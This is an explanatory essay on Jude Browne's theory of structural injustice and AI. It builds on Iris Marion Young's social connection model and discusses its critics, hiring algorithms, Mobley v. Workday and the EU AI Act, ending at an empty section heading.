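# Jude Browne on artificial intelligence and structural injustice

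## Young's theory of injustice without a wrongdoer

Structural injustice is serious disadvantage that many people and institutions produce together while acting within accepted rules and norms, so no wrongdoer explains it. The idea has a long history, but the American political theorist Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) popularised the term in her late work, according to *Structural injustice*, a survey article in *Philosophy Compass*. The political theorist Jude Browne has since applied Young's account to artificial intelligence (AI). Browne argues that many harms connected with AI cannot be traced to a culprit, and that law and politics that rely on finding one will miss these harms.

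Browne is Head of the Department of Politics and International Studies at Cambridge and a Fellow of King's College, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Jude Browne*. She also directs the university's Centre for Gender Studies but is on leave while she heads the department. Her chapter "AI & Structural Injustice: A Feminist Perspective" appeared in *Feminist AI* (2023). That year she also published an article on the political implications of untraceability in *Contemporary Political Theory*, and a version of it became a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), which she edited with Maeve McKeown. Two interview papers with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney followed in 2024. Her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025) covers reproductive and genetic technologies as well as AI.

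Browne's theory starts from Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after Young's death. Young had not finished it. Her husband, David Alexander, wrote in the preface that apart from minor editing the text was as she had left it on her computer in 2005. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2011) pointed out in a review of the book that this cannot be quite right, since the first chapter discusses the financial collapse that began in 2008. Readers cannot tell how much an editor changed. The lists and labels in Young's earlier essays also do not quite match the book's. This is one reason interpretations of Young differ.

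### The story of Sandy

Young explained her theory through an invented case, which she told at length in a 2003 lecture, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, and used again in the book. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her city-centre apartment building to turn it into condominiums, and she has to leave. At first this looks like an opportunity, because the building is falling apart, the rent is too high, and her commute takes two buses and more than three hours a day. She looks for somewhere nearer work, and an agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her.

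However, the few rental flats near the mall are very expensive. Most of what she can afford in the suburbs is on the far side of the city, so she puts her savings into a down payment on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job, where the children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. Sandy no longer has the money and faces homelessness.

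Young argued that Sandy's situation is an injustice and not just a misfortune. Sandy has a steady job, looks after her children and follows the rules, so no moral failing of hers explains it. Nor is she unlucky in the way that someone struck by lightning is, because anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing will have too few decent cheap homes. According to *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013), Young accepted that Sandy could have trained for better-paid work before having children, but thought such facts had little bearing on whether her situation was unjust. Young asked instead whether anyone should be in so vulnerable a position.

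Young argued that neither law nor custom required the landlord, the most obvious person to blame, to refuse to sell the building or to find Sandy another flat. Requiring this of landlords would itself be a structural change, she added, since it would give owners more influence over who gets housing. Sandy's employer gives her regular work, and low pay in unskilled jobs is only one of several conditions that constrain her. Well-off professionals who once again want to live in the centre give investors a reason to pay for luxury conversions, but no one can show that a particular buyer's decision led Sandy's landlord to sell.

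Policy is the harder case. Young observed that many European countries do more to correct housing markets and still have many people in Sandy's position, which suggests that no single measure explains it. But she also named the absence of large-scale non-profit housing as a condition of the shortage, and one could fairly call that absence a choice by governments. Browne, in her chapter in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, allows that an inadequate policy or a nasty landlord may be part of the explanation, but argues that such wrongs do not explain everything.

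Retellings differ on how much wrongdoing Sandy meets. In the Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), everyone she deals with acts lawfully and treats her decently, whereas Risse reports that in the book she encounters some discrimination as a single mother. Young's argument holds in either version, because even if the authorities punished every landlord who discriminated, the flats near the mall would still be too few and too expensive.

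### What makes an injustice structural

Young's account of structure drew on several theorists, including the sociologists Peter Blau and Anthony Giddens. Blau described society as a space of positions, each defined by its relation to the others. A tenant, an owner of apartment complexes and the head of a zoning board, for example, have very different options, though all of them face constraints. Giddens argued that people rely on existing rules and resources when they act, and that their actions keep those rules and resources in place. Sandy does this herself. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because people around her think of suburbs as more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, they make it true, because the suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city districts lose residents and money.

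Young drew on the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's observation that past actions become fixed in people's physical surroundings. For example, planners long ago decided where highways and rail lines would run, and their decisions now limit where a worker can live. Sartre also used the term "counter-finalities" for collective results that nobody intends and that may defeat the intentions of everyone involved. One example is a large number of city residents skimping on food and dental care to pay the rent, which presumably no one wants.

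By the book's definition, an injustice is structural when social processes expose many people to a "systematic threat" of being dominated or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes enable others to dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities (quoted in Beck 2020, *Two forms of responsibility*). Because the definition requires only a threat, Sandy suffers the injustice before she loses her home, and so does a tenant in the same position who happens to find a flat in time. The definition also covers people who gain from the arrangement, many of whom have done nothing that their neighbours would call wrong.

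### Two models of responsibility

If nobody is to blame for Sandy's position, people tend to conclude that nobody is responsible for it either. Young thought they concluded this because they relied on a single idea of responsibility, which she called the liability model. Law and everyday morality ordinarily use this model, which assigns responsibility by finding the agent whose action caused a harm, in order to blame, punish or charge that agent. The agent may be a person, a company or a government.

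Lawyers distinguish two forms of liability. Under fault liability, a person is held responsible for a harm because she did something wrong. A court asks whether her action caused the harm, whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew enough about the situation, and a good excuse can reduce or remove her responsibility. Strict liability does not require fault. An owner may have to pay when her property damages someone else's, even if she meant no harm and could not have controlled what happened, and an organisation may have to answer for what people under its command do.

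Young placed both forms within the liability model. Under either form, a court examines past events to decide who should pay or be punished, and finding one party liable usually clears the other suspects. Strict liability therefore does not solve Sandy's problem. A court would not need to prove that a landlord or a bank behaved badly, but it would still have to identify the party whose property, employees or actions did the damage.

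Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who contributes to unjust social processes shares a responsibility to work with others to change them. In the 2003 lecture she called this "political responsibility".

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| What one looks for | The agent whose action caused a harm | The processes that produce an unjust outcome, and the people who take part in them |
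| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to a finished event | Mainly forward, to changing a process that is still going on |
| Background conditions | Normal and acceptable; the harm is a departure from them | Open to question; the accepted rules may be the source of the harm |
| Who bears responsibility | The agent at fault or strictly liable; others usually go free | Everyone who contributes, including people whom the process harms |
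| What discharges it | Punishment, compensation or other redress | Collective action to change the process |

Young wanted to keep the liability model for the cases that fit it. She wrote that banks that engage in redlining (refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods) and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and some form of punishment. But she objected to applying the model to a general housing shortage, where accusations tend to make people defensive and to divide those who would have to cooperate on a remedy.

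The contrast in time between the models is a matter of emphasis. Legislators hope that punishment will deter future offences, and reformers have to study the history of a housing market before they can change it. Beck doubts that the direction of time separates the models at all, since law both forbids future harms and penalises past ones. The difference in purpose is easier to defend. A historian of Sandy's city might study planning decisions from decades ago without wanting anyone to be punished for them.

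Political responsibility also leaves people much discretion. Young distinguished it from a duty, which a person fulfils by performing a prescribed action. A responsibility is for an outcome, and people must judge for themselves how to bring it about. Someone concerned about homelessness might begin by persuading others that it is an injustice and that they all take part in the processes behind it. Young used "political" to mean any activity in which people organise together to change their common arrangements. This includes using the state, though she doubted that states would act well without pressure from citizens.

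One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answered with a set of considerations for deciding where to act. The lecture lists connection, power, privilege and interest; in the book, collective ability replaces connection. A property developer or a housing official has power over the market. An affluent tenant has little power but has privilege, and can adapt to changed circumstances without serious loss. Sandy has neither, but she has the strongest interest in change and knows things about the housing market that officials may not. Young therefore included victims among those responsible and thought they should often take the lead.

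Young saw that these considerations can conflict, because the people with the most power over a structure are often those with the most interest in keeping it. She concluded that less powerful people have to press the powerful to act. This is sensible advice, but it does little to determine how much any one person owes. Beck judges the criteria too vague to determine that, and notes that Young conceded the point.

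### What Young took from Hannah Arendt

The separation of responsibility from guilt owes much to Hannah Arendt, the German-born political thinker who wrote about the aftermath of Nazism. Arendt objected to Germans who declared after the war that the whole nation was guilty, because the declaration, though it sounded honourable, hid the people who had committed crimes or supported them. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote. In her view, guilt singles a person out for what that person did, but citizens can bear collective responsibility for what others did in the name of their political community.

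Young adopted Arendt's idea that people can be responsible without being guilty. Arendt held that citizens bear collective responsibility because they belong to a political community. Young called it "a mystification" to hold people responsible merely because they are members, and argued that they are responsible because they contribute to the processes that produce the injustice. She also objected that Arendt's version, like guilt, concerns the past, while hers concerns what people should do next.

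Because Young bases responsibility on contribution rather than membership, it can extend across borders. Her other main example is the sweatshop, where workers in poorer countries sew clothes in miserable conditions for buyers in richer ones. The buyers and the workers share no state, but the buyers still have some responsibility because their purchases help to sustain the demand for which the factories produce. A drawback of this view appears in a case that Beck describes, of a completely isolated country whose rulers brutally repress its inhabitants. Outsiders contribute nothing to the repression, so on Young's account they would have no political responsibility to help end it. Many people would think that they did have one, on humanitarian grounds.

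Scholars disagree about how well Young read Arendt. *Debating Collective Responsibility* (2017) argues that Arendt's concept of collective responsibility is forward-looking, and so closer to Young's than Young believed. Beck finds less support for Young in Arendt's writings. He cites posthumously published lectures, which Young does not mention, where Arendt discusses a "responsibility for the world" that only powerlessness excuses. This implies that people who could have acted but refused may deserve blame, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between blame and political responsibility.

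The division is open to question whatever Arendt meant. Young held that others may criticise people who do too little or nothing about structural injustice, but should not blame them. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, objected early on that this is inconsistent over time, because a person who ignored a responsibility to act last year seems to be at fault this year. Beck agrees, and the objection is a good one, but it does not undermine the analysis of Sandy's case. A comfortable homeowner who ignores every campaign for affordable housing may be to blame for ignoring them, but it would still be impossible to show that she put Sandy out of her home.

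## Can blame be traced? Browne and Young's critics

Browne builds her own theory on that impossibility. In her chapter in Browne and McKeown's collection, she argues that untraceability defines structural injustice. By untraceability she means that the causes are too convoluted to trace meaningfully to an agent at fault at a given time and place. Young often made the same point but did not include it in her definition of structural injustice. Browne admits that she selects the parts of Young's unfinished work that support her reading, and that the result is stricter than anything Young wrote. In *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book, Browne (2025) acknowledges that sharpening the line between liability and structural injustice goes against current thinking.

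Young thought it easy to identify people who contribute to a process such as a housing shortage, but difficult to show how one person's or one firm's action harmed a particular person. Browne calls such contributions structural actions, by which she means the habits, expressed beliefs and actions through which people legitimately pursue their own interests. Any link between them and a particular injustice is speculative. She compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand in reverse, because self-interested people who do nothing wrong unintentionally produce a public harm rather than the efficient market Smith described. Browne judges legitimacy by the laws and moral norms of the time, so it varies between societies.

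Her definition therefore has two conditions, that the link is untraceable and that no rule is broken, and they do not always occur together. Anyone can trace Sandy's move to the landlord who sold her building, although he broke no rule. In *Legal, Moral and Structural Actions, Injustices and Responsibilities*, an appendix to the book, Browne (2025) lists legal injustices (traceable breaches of the law), moral injustices (traceable breaches of social norms) and structural injustices (the results of masses of untraceable actions). This list has no clear place for a traceable harm that breaks no rule. In a society that accepts slavery, for example, an owner who sells a child away from its mother obviously wrongs identifiable people but breaks no law or social norm.

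### Wrongful causes in the background

Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, whose 2019 book *Structural Injustice* Browne quotes, doubt that anyone can separate structural injustices with fairly innocent causes from those that involve exploitation or exclusion. Their examples of structural injustice include human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression. Browne accepts that poverty pushes people into the hands of traffickers and that the causes are hard to disentangle. But she argues that trafficking a person is still a traceable wrong, which the liability model should deal with.

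A case that Catherine Lu describes in the same collection illustrates this reply. In 1982, a man in Vancouver killed Mary Johns, an Indigenous woman. He paid women to drink until they died of alcohol poisoning. Several died, but a court convicted him of manslaughter for only one death, and he served six years. According to the interim report of Canada's national inquiry, Indigenous women are twelve times more likely than other women in Canada to be murdered or go missing. Lu argues that punishing individual killers, though important, will not remove this vulnerability. Browne can therefore separate the killer's crime from the social conditions that exposed his victims to it.

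However, the inquiry also found that the vulnerability is rooted in colonisation, which governments pursued deliberately. People are therefore to blame for some of the background too, though most of them are dead. On Browne's strict definition, many real cases would be only partly structural, because "structural injustice" would describe only the part that nobody's wrongdoing explains. She seems willing to accept this, since she wants people to ask which aspects of an injustice are structural and to treat those aspects differently.

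### The rock and the switches

Young assumed that a person is liable for a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without that person's action. Barry and Macdonald reject this assumption in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* They imagine ten people who push a rock down a hill, where it crushes a car. Any five of them could have moved the rock, so the car would have been crushed even if one of them had not pushed. All ten are still jointly and severally liable, which means that the car's owner could recover the whole cost from any one of them.

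Browne agrees that all ten people who pushed the rock are liable, but denies that the example counts against Young, because Young's liability model includes strict liability and would cover them. She adds that pushing a rock to crush a car is a wrongful act, not a structural action. But Barry and Macdonald do not say that the ten meant to crush the car, and they use the example only to show that liability does not require a decisive contribution. Their test is whether a person could reasonably have foreseen a harm and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. They also find it odd to excuse people for following current norms when the question is what the norms ought to be.

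They also describe forms of liability that do not require tracing a harm to an individual. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner has proposed "network share liability", under which each member of a business network that caused damage would pay according to its share in the network. Some tort theorists would shift the burden of proof when several firms have made a harmful chemical and nobody knows whose product injured whom. A court would only need to know how a class of actors relates to a class of harms.

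This is a serious challenge to Browne. She holds people politically responsible because they contribute to an injustice, so she too needs grounds for believing that they do. Barry and Macdonald argue that working out who belongs to an unjust process is about as hard as working out who caused the harm. Browne could reply that we know affluent tenants as a class push up rents, even if we do not know which of them displaced whom. But network share liability requires no more than that. The remaining difference is practical, since a court can list the firms in an industry and estimate their shares, but almost everyone in a city, including Sandy, takes part in its housing market.

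Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young by arguing that attempts to extend liability fail. For example, the philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity fits a conspiracy whose members share a plan, but nobody plans a housing shortage. This objection does not apply to Barry and Macdonald's test of foreseeable and avoidable harm, which does not require a shared plan.

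Andrea Sangiovanni's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, comes closer to Young's cases. Someone has wired a man to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each in a different person's house. If everybody flips their switch, the man is in severe pain, but no single switch makes a discernible difference. Each switch also controls the lights in the house, so unless people organise to rewire the network, they cannot light their homes without adding to the current. Everyone knows this. Sangiovanni concludes that people who remain indifferent to such effects when they have reasonable alternatives treat the victim as an inferior. He therefore regards structural injustice as a form of indirect discrimination, in which apparently neutral behaviour disadvantages a particular social group, which would bring it within the liability model.

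Browne replies that torturing a captive is far from the ordinary conditions that interested Young, and that the link between switch and victim is too direct. We already know who is connected to the man, so strict liability would cover them. She also argues that people in ordinary life lack reasonable alternatives, since no individual can replace a society's accepted practices.

Her point about directness is sound, because an electrician could follow the wire from any house to the man, but nobody could follow a rent payment to a homeless person in the same way. Her point about alternatives is weaker. She calls the people with the switches initially ignorant and takes Sangiovanni to assume that individuals could simply choose to act differently, but he stipulates that they know what they are doing and can stop only by organising together. Tamara Jugov, who praises Browne's chapter in a 2025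 review of Browne and McKeown, avoids this problem. She argues that people in the torture case know exactly what would end their part in the harm, while people who know that they take part in global capitalism or racism may not know what would end theirs.

Browne may also underestimate what one person can start. In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin objects that theorists wrongly reduce the relation between structures and actions to constraint. In her chapter in Browne and McKeown, she discusses Rosa Parks, who broke the rules of racial segregation by refusing to give up her bus seat. Parks acted as an individual, but Marin argues that her act succeeded as resistance only because a public formed around it. Marin therefore gives individuals a larger role than Browne does, but still holds that they cannot change a structure alone.

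### Rosa and the liability scale problem

Nussbaum thought her objection about neglected responsibilities followed simply from the logic of "ought", since someone who ought to act and does not has done something wrong. Browne answers with another Rosa, who rents a house in the suburbs of London with her partner and children because she has to live within commuting distance of her job. Competition for scarce housing prices poorer people out of the city, and her household is part of that competition. Browne thinks it would be well worth Rosa campaigning for affordable housing and persuading others to join her, but denies that she is at fault if all she does is vote for councillors who promise to tackle homelessness. No one could trace a particular person's homelessness to Rosa's tenancy, because the causes might include family poverty, bad schools, an unstable economy, an abusive relationship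 and mental illness.

Browne adds that even if Rosa were at fault for homelessness, she would be connected just as loosely to a great many other injustices. Browne asks whether Rosa must take up 2,000 of them, or 20,000, and argues that Nussbaum would have to answer "all of them". Browne calls this the liability scale problem. Nobody could practise a politics that demanded so much of each person.

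The difficulty of tracing causes clears Rosa of blame for renting the house. But Nussbaum blames people like Rosa for doing nothing afterwards, which can be established without tracing a cause. The scale problem bears on this neglect only if Rosa must do something about every injustice to which she contributes. A critic could make the weaker claim that she must do something about at least some of them. This would not give her 20,000 obligations, but she would still be at fault if she never did anything about any injustice. She might meet this demand with little effort. Goodin and Barry, in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, argue that people should take a stand against structural injustice even when doing so is likely to be futile.

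### Imperfect responsibility

Browne's account of what Rosa does owe comes close to this weaker claim. Moral philosophers traditionally distinguish perfect duties, such as keeping a promise, from imperfect duties, such as charity, which leave people free to choose whom to help and how. Jeffrey Reiman mentioned in passing, in a 2012 article criticizing Young, that responsibility for structural injustice might be an imperfect duty. Browne adopts the idea but calls it imperfect responsibility, because Young contrasted responsibility with duty (though not consistently, as Browne points out).

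Browne also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's account of human rights. No one can do everything that would secure everyone's rights, so Sen asks people to consider reasonably what they can do and choose sensibly. So Rosa might do little or nothing about most injustices and put serious effort into one, depending on her position and resources. But Sen's argument supports a wider responsibility than Browne's. He rejects the assumption that we owe others nothing unless we have harmed them, whereas Browne bases responsibility on contribution. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* attacks that basis, arguing that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility.

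Imperfect responsibility solves the scale problem, but it does not answer Nussbaum's objection, because people can fail in an imperfect duty. A rich man who never gives to anyone has failed in charity, even though no particular beggar had a claim on his money. Beck applies this reasoning to structural injustice, arguing that because people can contribute to change in so many ways, blaming someone for not taking a particular action is normally unreasonable. But people can deserve blame for doing nothing, doing too little or making matters worse, as when a very powerful person spends large sums lobbying for regressive policies. Browne could concede this without giving up much, since it would not make Rosa liable for homelessness.

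Rosa is also the easiest case for Browne. A housing ministry has far more power than a tenant and far fewer problems to deal with, so the scale problem hardly excuses it. Jugov warns that if states and political elites get a "free pass" for past neglect, they may have less incentive to act in future. Guljar answers with "transformative sanctions", punitive measures that aim to disrupt an unjust structure and are imposed regardless of what the agent deserves. These would supply an incentive without blame. But Guljar would decide whom to sanction by Young's considerations, such as power and privilege, which are vague, and that vagueness matters more when the result is a penalty.

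### Injustice or misfortune?

Reiman's main objection was that Young had no theory of justice and so could not distinguish injustice from bad luck. Sandy may just be an innocent person in trouble, whom others should help out of kindness. Browne replies that people are responsible because they contribute to processes whose effects are often predictable and routine, not because they pity a stranger. This explains who should respond, but it does not fully explain why Sandy's situation is unjust. Travellers who unknowingly spread a new virus also contribute to suffering, but most people would call the result a misfortune rather than an injustice.

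Estlund (2020) calls a more general form of this difficulty the culprit problem: how can something be wrong if there are no culprits? In *Rage Against the Machine*, Collins sets out the dilemma that Estlund later developed from it. If injustice requires culprits, the term cannot cover racial and gender disparities that nobody's misconduct fully explains. If injustice does not require culprits, it is unclear why anyone may resent these disparities, since a hurricane could leave people just as badly housed and it makes no sense to resent a hurricane.

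Collins answers that people can direct their resentment at the structure itself. She sees a social structure as an object made up of people in related roles, which survives when new people take over the roles. Anger at such an object can still do what blame is supposed to do, such as register a protest or bring people's moral understanding closer together, because other people hear it. Browne especially needs an argument like this because her definition of structural injustice excludes any part of an injustice that culprits explain. Estlund, by contrast, notes that many structural injustices have some culprits, including negligent and dead ones.

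### From untraceable to traceable

Although Browne defends Young against these critics, she rejects Young's view that political responsibility applies only to structural injustice. She sees it as a stage that comes before action on any injustice, structural or not. Her example is the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, who addressed a United Nations climate conference in 2018. Thunberg wanted people to change how whole societies live, but she also wanted governments and companies to stop abuses already known to be wrong and to accept new rules. In her appendix, Browne treats legal, moral and structural responsibility as three parts of political responsibility. Young's scheme may be less rigid than Browne suggests, since Young's idea of political action included using the state, and citizens in her account could presumably campaign for new laws.

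Browne's other change is more original. She argues that an injustice can move from one kind to the other as knowledge improves. She quotes the broadcaster David Attenborough, who said in 2019 that fifty years earlier "we didn't know that we were changing the climate". On her account, people's contributions to warming were then structural actions, because nobody could have traced their effects. Scientists later found ways to trace them. Once people know of such a link, they may come to see an action as a moral matter, as many now see recycling plastic. Campaigners may then persuade legislators to make it a legal matter, for instance by banning plastics in certain contexts. Browne adds that an injustice can also move the other way, as when people hand over decisions to neural networks whose workings are obscure.

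The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how changes in atmospheric carbon dioxide would affect the earth's temperature, so "could not have known" is truer of ordinary motorists in 1969 than of governments and oil companies. The motorist example also relies on a looser standard of tracing than the story of Rosa. Scientists have shown that emissions as a whole warm the planet, but not that one motorist's journeys flooded a particular house. If knowing the total effect of emissions is enough to make driving traceable, knowing the total demand for housing should make Rosa's tenancy traceable too. If Browne requires a link between individuals, most people's contributions to climate change are still untraceable.

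The transition is more plausible for large emitters. In May 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Royal Dutch Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions significantly, though an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. Bziuk (2025) points out in *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice?* that Shell neither causes climate change alone nor can solve it alone, but argues that Young's social connection model still explains why the company is responsible. If Bziuk is right about the original ruling, judges can impose a legal responsibility on grounds other than fault. Browne's view allows this, since she favours laws that bind people without first establishing that they are to blame.

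If a new scientific method can turn a structural injustice into a fault-based one, untraceability looks like a limit of present knowledge. Two families might lose their homes to floods with the same causes, sixty years apart, and only the earlier loss would be purely structural. Young suggests that untraceability is more permanent, because she wrote that it is in the nature of structural processes that no one can trace their effects to particular contributors. Browne takes a position between these views, holding that some injustices will become traceable and that others may never do so. When millions of decisions combine to raise rents, for instance, there may be no fact about which tenant caused which part of the rise, so a better method would have nothing to discover.

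Better knowledge would not by itself create fault. If Rosa learned exactly how much her tenancy added to local rents, she would still be breaking no law or accepted norm. People would first have to decide that renting in such conditions was wrong, or legislators would have to restrict it. These decisions are political, which supports Browne's claim that political responsibility comes first. But if tracing Rosa's contribution would not put her at fault, untraceability cannot be the only thing that separates structural from fault-based injustice.

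Some links are hard to trace because someone benefits from keeping them obscure. Barry and Macdonald recall that for years clothing companies cited their long chains of subcontractors as evidence that they could not control abuses in foreign factories. Activists exposed the connections and demanded that companies monitor their suppliers, and the legal principle of due diligence increasingly includes a duty to look for such harms. Before that, a company that chose not to look could have described its orders as legitimate business with no traceable link to any injured worker. Browne's definition would have supported that description unless she also counted the failure to investigate as a fault.

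## AI harms and the limits of liability law

Browne introduces her argument about AI with a fatal accident. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the car failed, had been streaming a television show. Browne notes that most thinking about harm from AI concerns questions of liability, such as whether Vasquez was guilty of negligent homicide. A structural question would be which decisions people will still make for themselves in future, and why that matters.

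Herzberg's death had several causes. Investigators found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians outside designated crossings, that the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and that it supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This division of blame may have been unfair, but investigators could establish which people and organisations were involved and what each had done.

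Nobody could do this for the gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. A bank that automates its lending and a hospital that automates its appointments each have ordinary reasons for doing so, and neither decides how much human judgement a society keeps. Browne makes a similar point about work. She is less interested in whether a robot replaces a particular driver or doctor than in the shrinking overall range of jobs for humans. An employer who automates to save money normally breaks no law or norm. A worker may even lose her job at a firm that automated nothing, because its customers moved to an automated competitor.

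Whether this is an injustice depends on what happens to the workers. Few people would object if automation gave everyone shorter hours and a secure income, but it would meet Young's definition if it left large groups without a livelihood while others grew rich from it.

### Ground truth and opacity

The second chapter of Browne's book, *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth* (2025), takes its title from the technical term "ground truth", which means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. For software that recognises cats, these are labels that people have attached to photographs. There is no such simple fact for software that ranks job applicants, so developers have to choose a substitute, such as whether managers hired similar people in the past. Browne cites Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who pointed out that what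 counts as true for an algorithm depends on what its designer wants. Browne thinks people should remember this when they hand human roles to AI.

A particular company chose the label, so that choice can be traced. The records behind the label are harder to trace because thousands of managers may have produced them over decades, each with their own habits and under pressures that nobody wrote down.

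AI may also make it possible to trace harms that were once untraceable. In her chapter in Browne and McKeown, Browne points out that machine learning can reveal patterns in human behaviour that nobody could see before, for instance in data from face-recognition cameras or from wearable devices that record the activity of hundreds of millions of people.

Browne's example of a change in the opposite direction is the obscurity of neural networks, which combines two problems: carelessness or intent can be hard to prove, and the responsible party can be hard to identify. The first can occur without the second. If a neural network rejects a loan application, the bank may be unable to explain why, but it is clear which bank used the network. Harm comes closer to being untraceable in Browne's sense when many systems react to one another, as when competing landlords use software that sets rents based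 partly on other rents.

### How a hiring algorithm could reject Sandy

Recruitment shows how traceable and structural causes combine. Browne has discussed digitised interviewing, according to Harrison's review of *Feminist AI*. Suppose Sandy, still living in her old flat, applies for a better job on the other side of the city. The employer uses software that predicts how long applicants will stay. The vendor trained it on staff records, using whether each person was still employed after one year as the ground truth. People with long journeys to work tended to leave sooner, so the software gives Sandy a low score and she doesn't get an interview.

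A court could trace much of this to the vendor and the employer. The vendor chose the label and allowed the software to use home addresses. The employer bought the software, decided which scores to reject, and perhaps never checked the results. If the rejected districts were mainly Black, the applicants might have a strong claim for racial discrimination. Sandy might have no claim, because discrimination law covers grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but not living far from work.

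The court could not establish why affordable flats are so far from good jobs. The prediction is also correct, since people with exhausting commutes do leave sooner. The vendor could remove addresses from the data, which would help Sandy with this application, but she would still have to travel three hours a day if she got the job. Other employers might also reject her for reasons related to where she lives, such as wanting staff who can cover a shift at short notice.

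Developers have devised many statistical tests of whether an algorithm treats groups equally. Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that algorithmic fairness, the field that studies such tests, does not currently cover structural injustice. In Sandy's case, for example, the software could select equal proportions of Black and white applicants and still reject nearly everyone whom high rents had forced to live far from work.

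### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing how much of such a process courts can address. According to HR Dive, Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

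In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed a nationwide collective action by applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court found they had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", namely that Workday used AI recommendations to rate or filter applicants. Workday argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The judge disagreed, and on 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the parties were still gathering evidence. The plaintiffs have not yet proved discrimination. Workday denies it and says its tools "do not make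 hiring decisions", CCStartup reports.

The case complicates the view that AI makes harms harder to trace. If a hundred managers had each slightly preferred younger applicants, Mobley could hardly have proved discrimination by any of them. Because the employers used one vendor's software, he has one defendant and one set of records. He also doesn't have to explain how the software works, because a disparate-impact claim depends mainly on comparing results between groups. Automation may thus have made it possible to trace a disadvantage that was previously scattered among employers. This is a version of the transition that Browne describes from structural to fault-based injustice.

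Even a complete victory against Workday would leave older applicants with other disadvantages. They may lack recent qualifications because employers prefer to train younger staff, or may have been out of work since their industry declined. A court can order Workday to pay damages or change its software, but it has no defendant to hold liable for an industry's decline.

Political decisions also affect which harms courts can address. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, but people who cannot afford to sue have lost some protection, even though the causes of their rejection are no harder to trace than before.

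### Are the EU's rules based on liability?

Browne thinks the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than any other political measure in trying to "locate (or deter)" whoever directly causes harm with AI. She also counts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and international ethics frameworks for AI as liability-based. She considers such measures vital but thinks they do little to address the structural effects of AI.

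The GDPR lets people claim compensation for breaches and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit-scoring agency itself makes such a decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. European judges might therefore reject a vendor's argument that its customers make the final choice.

Young's liability model covers moral as well as legal fault, so it also applies to ethics codes. Companies usually adopt these codes voluntarily and face no legal penalty for ignoring them, but outsiders can blame a company for failing to meet its code even if they cannot sue it.

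The AI Act is the hardest to classify. It bans a few uses of AI and lists others as high-risk, including recruitment. Vendors of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible before they sell anything. Authorities can fine a company that neglects these duties even if its system has hurt nobody, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation. (The duties for recruitment software were originally to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest.)

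None of this closely resembles a court working out who caused an accident. Browne's word "deter" partly answers this objection, because the AI Act does attach duties and penalties to identifiable companies. But so does almost every regulation, including rules on fire exits. If that makes a law liability-based, then so are the laws Browne herself favours, which, like most of the duties in the AI Act, bind institutions without a finding of fault.

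A better criticism is that the Act mostly deals with one system at a time. A vendor has to show that its hiring software meets certain standards, but no official has to consider what happens when most employers in a country use such software. However, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, which include harmful effects on society as a whole. This is closer to Browne's structural perspective, although the companies make the assessment themselves and the Act leaves much of it to their judgment.

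### Britain's "pro-innovation" approach

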